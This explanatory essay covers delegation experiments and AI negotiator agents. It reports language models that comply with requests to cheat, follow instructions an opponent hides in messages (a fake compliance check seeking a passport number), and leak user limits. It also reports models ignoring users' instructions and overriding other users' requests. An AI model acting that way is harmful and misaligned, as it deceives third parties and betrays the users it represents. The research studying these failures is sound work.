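In a *dictator game*, one player decides how to split money with a recipient who has no say. In the experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals either made this decision repeatedly themselves or hired agents to make it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The principals tended to choose the agents who gave away the least, according to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022).

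Suppose a principal has $10 and would be ashamed to give away less than $3. She can hire one of three agents, who usually give $3, $1 and nothing. If she picks the last, she can keep all $10 without deciding herself to give nothing. Agents who want to be hired then have a reason to give less. The explanation, as summarised in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher 2012), is that the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is just carrying out orders.

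Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment tested whether delegation also protects people from blame. Groups of four had 20 points to share. The first player could give everyone 5 points, choose an unfair division that gave 9 each to herself and the second player and 1 each to the two receivers, or leave the choice to the second player. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the others. In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a die, which had a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair division.

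The table shows how many points receivers took away, on average, after an unfair division.

| Who made the unfair choice | From the first player | From the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player, who could have delegated to the second player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player, who could have used the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die, after the first player delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

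First players seem to have expected this. When receivers could punish, 56 per cent of first players delegated to the second player, compared with 17 per cent when receivers could not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning first players 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for the fair division and 4.73 for the unfair one. When people played ten rounds in changing groups, delegation became more common over time, and receivers did not learn to punish it more.

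But shifting the blame did not make outcomes noticeably less fair. When receivers could punish, 61 per cent of groups ended up with the fair division if delegation was possible and 63 per cent if it was not, because most second players who got to choose chose fairly.

The die is the closest thing in this experiment to a machine. First players who let the die choose lost more than twice as many points as those who let a person choose, but fewer than those who made the unfair choice themselves. If people think of an AI system as more like a die than a person, someone who delegates to an AI system may escape only part of the blame.

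People can also escape some blame by acting through an intermediary, even one with no real choice. In Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), one player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to do so to an intermediary. An onlooker could then reduce the first player's earnings. If the first player kept all $10, onlookers took away $5.22 on average. If she sold the right for $10, they took away only $4.30, even though the poorer player again got nothing because the intermediary had to keep the whole sum to cover the price.

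This did not work in every version of the game. When the first player gained $10 by letting someone else take money from the poorer player, onlookers took away $3.67 on average, compared with $4.08 when nobody else was involved. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Programming a delegate in advance

Early experiments with machines gave more encouraging results. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), people bargained more fairly through a program than when they dealt with others directly, according to Fernández Domingos and colleagues. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people rely on social norms when they write a program. But they found the same effect when participants heard nothing about programming and only stated in advance what they would do in each possible situation,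 so deciding in advance may matter more than using a machine.

In a later study (2019), de Melo and colleagues found that people cooperated more in a social dilemma, a situation like the prisoner's dilemma, when they programmed machines to act for them. Programming seemed to make participants think more about long-term consequences.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a game much like the climate game in which Milinski and colleagues had students elect representatives. Each of six players had 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. Groups that failed to reach a target of 120 had a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had left, as in the earlier game.

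Some groups played in person. In other groups, players chose one of five ready-made programs before the game, none of which was labeled fair or selfish. In a third set, players configured their own programs by setting the first contribution and the response when the other five players together gave more than, less than or exactly a chosen amount.

Eight of the 12 groups that played in person reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 that used ready-made programs and 7 of the 8 that configured their own. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits de Melo and colleagues' findings. Delegating to people has had mixed effects in such games. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a study by Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani in which it helped groups reach a target, but the randomly chosen representatives in Milinski and colleagues' study did worse than people who played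 for themselves.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think programs help because they commit players to a strategy. People who play in person often contribute their fair share of 2 at first, then hold back to see whether others will make up the shortfall. Players who use a program can't abandon their strategy midway out of fear or revenge. Players also tended to avoid very selfish programs. Among those who configured their own, 31 per cent had it give 2 every round, 41 per cent had it give more when others gave less, and only 8 per cent had it give nothing.

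A program that makes up for others' selfishness can save the group at its owner's expense. Suppose one program never gives anything, four give 2 every round, and the sixth gives 4 in the first round and again after any round in which the other five give less than 10 in total. The other five give 8 every round, so the sixth always gives 4 and the group reaches exactly 120. The owner of the first program keeps 40, the owners of the next four keep 20 each, and the owner of the sixth has nothing left.

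Earnings varied more in the groups that used programs, and most players said they would rather play the game themselves next time. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest that the inequality may explain this preference. They also describe later research in which players could revise their programs during the game. These players still aimed for the target, and a bad first round affected them less than people who played without a program. Planning may therefore help even when people are free to abandon the plan.

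The evidence on bargaining is less consistent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite three studies of negotiation or trading in which people designed programs that were more selfish than people usually are in person. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people may change which negotiating tactics they endorse, often dramatically, after interacting with an artificial agent, so someone who gives her first AI negotiator fair instructions may not do the same for her second.

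The programs in the climate game followed a few fixed rules. Today's language models take instructions in ordinary language and work out the details themselves, so a principal can leave much more unsaid.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Leaving things unsaid makes it easier to be dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 Americans reported ten die rolls they saw on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so always reporting a six would earn 60 cents instead of 35. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report for them. The table shows roughly how many were completely honest.

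| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | State what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | 50% |
| Program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

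The last figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would usually have counted as a cheat. But the main results were the same when they compared the reported numbers instead. In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants who were offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever type of program it was, and they were honest at almost the same rates as in the first experiment.

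Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same result as cheating openly without having to write "if the die shows 1, report 6", which would make it hard to deny what she is doing.

In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, a rate similar to that for explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the model than from the human.

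The main difference was that the AI models complied more often than people with requests to cheat. When principals asked for as much cheating as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98 per cent. Many human agents reported the rolls honestly, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task in which cheating hurt a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Principals wanted machines to declare an average of 83 per cent of the income and humans 85 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. The models carried out about 60 per cent of requests to declare nothing, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong than misreporting a die roll. Across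 the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating.

Warnings generally made the models more honest. In the die game, three of the four models still complied with most requests for full cheating after a general reminder about fairness. In the tax task, the same reminder made every model except Llama mostly honest if it came at the end of the user's instructions. In both tasks, the most effective warning explicitly prohibited the particular kind of cheating and came at the end of the user's instructions. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may comply more or less often. The finding that people are less honest when they can give vague instructions does not depend on the model, because the first two experiments used simple programs.

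### Why machines made people more cooperative but less honest

Planning ahead favours cooperation in the climate game because even a selfish player has a reason to contribute. If all players give their fair share, they keep 20 each, but if they all give nothing, they keep only 4 each on average. In the die game, the most profitable plan is to report a six every time. Participants who wrote explicit rules had to think through every roll in advance. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a smaller share of them were honest than of those who reported rolls one at a time.

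The kind of instruction also matters. Players who configured a program for the climate game had to specify exactly what it would contribute, and participants who used explicit rules in the die game had to be just as specific, so neither group could use a vague goal to avoid stating a selfish choice. Researchers could test whether vagueness also undermines cooperation by giving players in the climate game a dial that runs from "reach the target" to "keep my money". If many chose a setting near the selfish end, the success of programmed groups would be partly due to their precise instructions.

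The experiments also differ in who bears the harm. In the die game, only the researchers lose money, which may make cheating feel harmless. But people don't always hold back when the victim is identifiable. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's principals left recipients with almost nothing, and some of Köbis and colleagues' participants wanted to withhold money from a charity that most of them strongly supported. In the climate game, the principal is one of the victims, so she can want her program to contribute purely out of self-interest.

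These differences could explain why the machine experiments had opposite results, but every pair of experiments differs in more than one respect, so comparing them can't identify which difference is responsible. The conflicting results cast doubt on any general claim that machines make people selfish or make them fair.

### Why this is not yet strategic delegation

In these experiments, principals could rarely gain from how other people reacted to their delegate's aims. Nobody responds to a report in the die game, and the recipient in a dictator game cannot refuse. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, receivers did react to delegation, but they were punishing a choice that had already been made, so a principal could not get a better offer from them by choosing a delegate with particular aims.

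An additional experiment by Köbis and colleagues comes closer to the choice of a representative, because principals chose among agents whose past reports they could see. The principals preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. But a dishonest agent earned them more money directly, so they would have had the same reason to choose one even if nobody else had known about it.

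In the climate game, other players' reactions could matter, but nobody could see another player's program before choosing their own. Suppose your program can give either 20 over the whole game or nothing. If the others cannot see your choice, they each have their program give 20. If they can see it and know you cannot change it, they are better off making up any shortfall, as the fair representatives often did in Milinski and colleagues' game. The table shows what you would keep.

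| Your program | Others cannot see it | Others see it before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gives nothing | 4 on average | 40 |

A selfish program is an excellent choice if the other players can see it and will give way, but a bad one if it is hidden from them. The experiment tested only hidden programs, so we can't infer from the players' cooperative choices what they would choose if they could pressure others with a program that visibly won't back down.

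A principal could also have reason to choose a fair machine when the other side can see how it behaves. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, but *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports that this gap disappears when language models act fairly, though not when they act selfishly or altruistically. A principal who expects this reaction has a strategic reason to send a fair machine even if she would rather be selfish, much as a firm's owner may want a manager who competes less aggressively when rivals would respond by doing the same.

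Researchers could test both possibilities by having the same people configure a program twice, once knowing that the other players would see its settings before choosing their own and once knowing that they would not. Moral distance and planning ahead should affect both choices similarly, although people may also behave better when watched. If players chose more selfish programs when others could see them, that would be good evidence of strategic delegation. If they chose fairer ones, researchers would still have to find out whether the players wanted to encourage cooperation or only to look good.

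## From electing people to configuring AI negotiators

An *AI negotiator* is an AI system that bargains or argues for a person or organisation under their instructions. Its user can tell it to bargain harder than she would herself, much as voters can elect a hawk. This helps her for Schelling's reason only if the other side can see the AI's harder aims and expects them to last, and only if the AI otherwise serves her well. An AI negotiator differs from an elected politician on each of these points and in how it is chosen.

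Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such agents with real goods. In December 2025, the AI company had its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what to sell or buy, at what prices and in what style. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without consulting anyone. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for comparison. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

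### Choosing aims for each deal

Unlike voters, who choose by majority from a few candidates for several years, a user sets an AI negotiator's aims alone, with little effort, and can set different ones for every deal. She does not depend on moderates being willing to run, and she has more reason to think about the consequences. A voter who backs a harmful hawk because it feels good loses almost nothing by doing so, since one ballot rarely decides an election, but a user who sends a hawk for the same reason bears all the harm herself.

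Setting aims separately also removes one of the main drawbacks of choosing a hawk. The union members in the earlier example had to settle for a mildly tough leader because the same person also handled their grievances. With one AI negotiator for pay and another for grievances, they could make the pay negotiator much tougher while keeping the other faithful. If the other conditions hold, people should therefore choose more biased delegates when they configure them than when they elect them.

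But users can choose only aims that the model will pursue. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a model may change its tone without bargaining any differently. In Project Deal, one participant's agent talked like a cowboy down on his luck, as requested. Others asked for hard bargaining, but Anthropic found that such aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, what a seller received or what a buyer paid.

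The stronger model did make a difference. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. It also completed about two more deals per person. So choosing a more capable negotiator mattered more than choosing a tougher one.

Tough instructions may still help, for two reasons. First, the estimates are imprecise. The figure for aggressive buyers is compatible with anything from a saving of about $3 per item to an extra cost of about $4, and a $3 saving would exceed the benefit of using the stronger model. Second, aggressive sellers asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and their items sold for about $6 more. The $6 difference shrank to about $1 once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices. These sellers may have owned better things. But if some of them asked for more than they needed, they gave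 their agents higher targets. The adjusted figure leaves out the effect of those targets because it measures only what an aggressive style adds once the asking prices are set.

A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), gives firmer evidence about models and instructions. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them, and the researchers then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected how well an agent negotiated more than its instructions did. Special training can make an even larger difference. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a small model trained to bargain as a buyer. Training raised its score, which rewards both reaching deals and getting good prices, from 0.01 to 0.77. The best commercial model in the comparison, GPT-5.4, scored 0.40.

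Other evidence suggests that instructions matter more than this. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write prompts for agents that negotiated for them. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the results varied more than when people negotiated with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that everyone in that experiment used the same model, so differences between people and their prompts could show more clearly. A user who writes a detailed strategy may also change her agent's behaviour more than one who mentions in a short interview that she likes to haggle.

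Many people may not want to hand over the bargaining. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with private values for each colour. Each person played three games, each with a different AI helper: an Advisor that suggested moves, a Coach that commented on the player's ideas, and a Delegate that made the moves itself. About 44 per cent preferred the Advisor, and only 19 per cent preferred the Delegate. Yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the Delegate, because people with an Advisor or Coach often changed or ignored good proposals. Someone who insists on an Advisor keeps the final decision and can still concede, so they cannot use the AI to commit themselves to a position.

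### What the other side can see

An AI's instructions are usually private, unlike a politician's record. An opponent who cannot see an instruction to bargain hard has no reason to give way to it, as with the manager's secret sales bonus. In Project Deal, the agents saw each other's messages but not each other's instructions, so the experiment tested tough tactics rather than commitment. Schelling would not have expected agents to get better prices because of a secret order to bargain hard.

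A user could tell the other side what instructions she gave her agent, but she could just as easily make them up. Her agent can write "I am not authorised to go below $70" whether or not this is true. In Sutan and Vranceanu's experiment, some proposers told a similar lie by falsely claiming to have delegated their decision. If many users lie this way, opponents will learn to ignore such statements, including the true ones.

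AI negotiators also reveal their users' limits by mistake. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 models in disputes over matters such as refunds, medical bills and deposits. Depending on the model, the agents revealed the minimum their user would accept in 2 to 80 per cent of cases. In one case, a broadband company had offered a $140 credit. The agent replied that its client would complain to the regulator unless she got at least $145, which was her actual minimum, and she got exactly that amount.

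The other side in these tests was a script that offered exactly the user's limit once the user's agent disclosed it. Liu first tested a simple rule-based agent, which normally won 70 per cent of the available gains above that limit. When the agent added one sentence stating the limit, it won none of them. The script exploits a disclosed limit more consistently than today's AI counterparties, which Liu notes often fail to do so.

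A leak that hurts an honest user can help one who has exaggerated their limit. Suppose a company will pay up to $100 to settle a complaint and can make only one offer. It offers $50 to agents it knows nothing about. The customer would accept as little as $30. The table shows what she gets for each limit she might give her agent.

| Limit given to the agent | Company does not learn the limit | Company learns the limit and believes it is final |
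|---|---|---|
| $30, her real limit | $50 | $30 |
| $70, an exaggerated limit | no deal | $70 |

A principal should tell her agent her real limit if it keeps secrets, but she does better to give it a false one if it leaks. The false limit is strategic delegation in its purest form, because the agent really does pursue an aim that its principal does not share.

The other side can also learn an agent's aims by dealing with it repeatedly. In the earlier market where two firms chose how much to produce, suppose one firm used a program that tried different outputs and kept the most profitable. Facing a manager with a sales bonus, that firm would end up producing less, without seeing the manager's contract. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) shows that people whose learning programs play a repeated game for them often have a reason to misreport their interests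 to those programs. The effect depends on repeated dealings, so it can arise in online advertising auctions but not in the sale of a single bicycle.

A model's reputation might have the same effect in one-off deals. Millions of people use the same few models, so a company that has bargained with one of them thousands of times knows roughly how it behaves. Choosing a model known for refusing poor offers would then resemble hiring a lawyer known for going to trial. But the company still wouldn't know what instructions a particular user had given the model.

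### Software that both sides can inspect

Software could also make an AI's aims much easier to see than any politician's. Suppose a neutral host ran both agents and showed each side the other's model and instructions. A user could then tell her agent to accept an equal split if the other agent had the same instruction, and to bargain hard otherwise. Her agent would act like the flexible lawyer in the divorce example, but neither side would have to rely on a lawyer's reputation.

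Inspection would also stop users from bluffing. If a user's instructions were "I would take $30, but pretend that I need $70", the company could read both numbers. To gain from visible instructions, the user would have to give the agent a real limit of $70 and risk it rejecting an offer of $60.

The company would still need to know that the agent will obey its instructions. Suppose the company can make one offer for dividing $100 and sees that the agent must refuse anything below $60. Offering $60 leaves the company $40. Offering $10 leaves it $90 if the agent disobeys and nothing if it obeys, so the low offer is better on average only if the agent disobeys more than 44 per cent of the time. In Liu's tests, the models agreed to terms below the user's limit in 1 to 26 per cent of cases. Even a fairly unreliable agent could therefore be a credible hawk if the company had only one chance to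 make an offer. If the company could offer $60 after a refusal, it would lose little by trying $10 first.

The larger difficulty is proving that an agent is using the instructions its user shows. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shared environments, where organisations agree on common rules, from open ones with no central authority. The operator of a shared marketplace could vouch for what each agent has been told. On the open internet, a user could show one set of instructions and run another, so the other side would have little reason to trust the ones it was shown.

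### Instructions that the user can rewrite

An elected hawk usually stays in office until the next election, but a user can rewrite her AI's instructions in seconds. In earlier models, contracts survived renegotiation because something made them hard to change, such as the cost of a side payment. An AI negotiator receives no fee, so its user can change its instructions without paying it to agree.

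In the complaint example, suppose the company sees the $70 limit but knows that the customer would accept $30 and can step in at any time. The company can offer $30 and wait for her to overrule her agent's refusal. The exaggerated limit then gains her nothing, but she does not lose the settlement either. If the instruction were locked so that she could not step in, the limit might get her a better offer, but it might also prevent a settlement.

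Project Deal met this condition, because nobody could intervene once trading began. But the other side could not see an agent's instructions, so users risked being stuck with a hawkish agent and could not benefit from the other side knowing that its instructions were fixed. Anthropic says that the lack of human involvement does not reflect how people should deploy agents in the real world. A service that lets users step in will be safer for them in most ways but will make it harder for them to commit.

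Negotiating quickly may have the same effect as locking an agent's instructions. If two agents can finish a negotiation in a few seconds, their users have no time to soften their instructions, even if the software would allow it. But a user could still reopen negotiations if the agents fail to reach a deal, and an opponent who expects this will wait for her to return.

Companies can commit to a tough negotiating position more easily than their customers can. A firm whose AI handles thousands of refund requests has good reason not to soften it for one complaint, because other customers' agents would learn to hold out too. Like Schelling's insurance company, the firm has a reputation to protect, and both sides know that a customer with one complaint does not.

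Some services ask the user to approve a deal before it takes effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting an AI act by itself but giving the user a short period to veto. The user then has the same role as a legislature that ratifies a treaty. Her veto helps in bargaining if the other side thinks she is harder to please than her agent. If it thinks she will approve almost anything, the veto protects her from her agent's mistakes but gives her no extra leverage.

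AI negotiators sometimes follow old instructions because they miss a change. In 30 per cent of Liu's situations, the user raised her limit partway through. Of the deals that the models reached afterwards, 13 per cent met the old limit but not the new one. A user who toughens her instructions during a negotiation may therefore get a deal that meets only her old limit. Such mistakes do not amount to commitment, because the other side cannot count on them.

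### Loyalty without a career or a constituency

An AI negotiator does not face re-election and has no fee that depends on settling quickly. An opponent cannot buy it off with a dollar, as the proposer could in Kockesen and Ok's example, but may be able to turn it against its user without paying anything. In some of Liu's tests, the other side hid instructions in its messages, such as a fake compliance check that asked for the customer's passport number. When the models received these instructions, they followed them 5 to 57 per cent of the time.

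Training a model to be helpful and honest can also make it a worse representative. If a seller asks how flexible the buyer is on price, a candid answer weakens the buyer's position. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Loyal Agents* that general ability did not prevent such failures. GPT-5.5 revealed a renter's budget and lease constraints during a negotiation. In financial advice, it changed its recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, although it had information about how much cash the user needed to keep available.

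Instructions may not be enough to correct such habits. Liu gave one model a checklist of its duties to the user, but this did not significantly improve how well it represented users. Huang and colleagues had more success with extra training. They rewarded small models for making progress on the user's task and penalised them for revealing anything an opponent could exploit, which cut leaks in single exchanges by 31 to 44 percentage points. Most users cannot retrain a model, so they depend on developers to do it.

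An AI may also serve the seller's interest without anyone asking it to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports that personal agents recommended more expensive options to users who seemed wealthier, even when the users had told them not to. A user who tells her agent about her finances so that it can bargain well may therefore pay more.

Sometimes the agent does not know what its user wants. In the book market, Anthropic compared each agent's ranking of ten books with its user's. After a five-minute chat, the two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly. In Project Deal, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Politicians may also not know what their voters want, but a legislator has years to find out.

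Users may not notice poor service. Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

A user who notices that her agent is too soft may compensate. If it tends to settle $10 below her limit and she needs $50, she can tell it that she needs $60. She is only trying to get a delegate that acts as she would, although someone reading her instructions would take her for a strategic hawk. She would give the same instruction even if the other side's offers were fixed in advance.

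### When harder aims would pay

These differences lead to a prediction for a single bargain in which the other side can give way. The table applies when the agent keeps its user's secrets unless she chooses to show the agent's instructions.

| | User can change the instructions at any time | Nobody can change the instructions until the talks end |
|---|---|---|
| Other side cannot see them | Faithful aims: hard ones gain nothing, but the user can rescue a failed deal | Faithful aims: hard ones gain nothing and lose some deals |
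| Other side can see them | Faithful aims: the other side waits for the user to give way | Harder aims, unless the other side is also committed or can go elsewhere |

Most consumers who use an AI negotiator today are probably in the top row. They should gain more from a capable model that keeps their limit secret than from one that pretends to have a higher limit. The bottom right is more likely to suit large companies, which can publish their terms and have a reputation to protect. Once a company has committed its agent, a customer does best to give way, as in the split of 100. Strategic delegation could then move money from customers to companies even if their models were equally good.

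If marketplaces let both sides publish and lock their instructions, each would want to do so first. If both committed at the same moment, they might make incompatible demands, like Schelling's two bargainers whose binding offers crossed in the post. Deals would probably fail more often in such markets than in markets where users can still step in. Instructions that depend on the other side's instructions could prevent this, but only if users chose to write them.

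### When faithful or softer aims would pay

A tough negotiator loses more when the other side can deal with someone else. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online business for a year and bargain with suppliers. The models bought least from the suppliers that conceded least. The suppliers' bargaining behaviour also had a fairly small effect on the terms of each deal. The buyer's share of the available gains differed by about 5 percentage points between types of supplier, compared with 20 points between the best and worst models. A tough seller would therefore lose customers and gain little on each deal.

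A very tough agent can lose the deal even when the other side has no one else to deal with. One of Liu's rule-based agents never conceded, and the other side walked away from it in 97 per cent of cases. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), which gave AI buyers and sellers different emotions, found a similar trade-off. Sellers' prices fell fastest when one side was angry, but angry buyers rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers reached the most deals.

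Friendliness seems to help when AI agents negotiate with each other. In an international competition at MIT, people wrote prompts for agents that bargained against one another. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better outcomes. A warm agent can still refuse a bad offer, so this is not evidence for doves. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), who ran the competition, also found that dominant agents were especially good at winning a larger share for themselves. A user might do best with an agent that is both pleasant and firm, a combination few voters can find in a single candidate.

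Softer aims help most when the two sides can create value together. In the chip game, players who were not using AI gained 21.6 per cent more when others used the Delegate, because its proposals were good for both sides. The Delegate's users may also have gained, though the evidence for this is weaker. Zhu and colleagues tested only one game and let players decide privately each turn whether to use the AI, so nobody could commit to anything. Still, an agent told to win as much as possible from each trade might have proposed fewer trades that others would accept.

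Separate agents can do badly even when nobody has told them to be tough. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that required them to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Users who share a task would therefore often do better with a common agent than with separate ones, much as two districts can do better with a president who limits both their budgets.

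### When users may choose hard aims by mistake

Users may choose tough agents even when they earn less, because a good price is easier to notice than a lost opportunity. Suppose a faithful agent gets $50 in every negotiation, while a tough one gets $70 half the time and nothing otherwise. The tough agent earns $35 on average. A user who remembers the $70 deals and blames the failures on stubborn opponents will think the tough agent is the better bargainer.

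She may also mistake toughness for ability, as voters seem to do when they take a candidate's hawkish positions as a sign of strength. An AI that refuses an offer in forceful language seems to be working hard for her. If developers compete for users who judge agents this way, they will have reason to make their models sound aggressive, whether or not this gets better deals. The participants in Project Deal could not tell a better negotiator from a worse one even after seeing the deals, so users' satisfaction would not be good evidence that an agent's toughness had helped them.

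People who make many similar deals should correct the mistake sooner. The owners in Huck and colleagues' experiment, who could see their profits every year, mostly learned to avoid aggressive managers. A company that can compare thousands of negotiations could learn in the same way. But someone who uses an AI to sell a car once every ten years has little feedback to learn from, and may keep using an aggressive negotiator that buyers can't recognise as aggressive until it has already lost her the sale.
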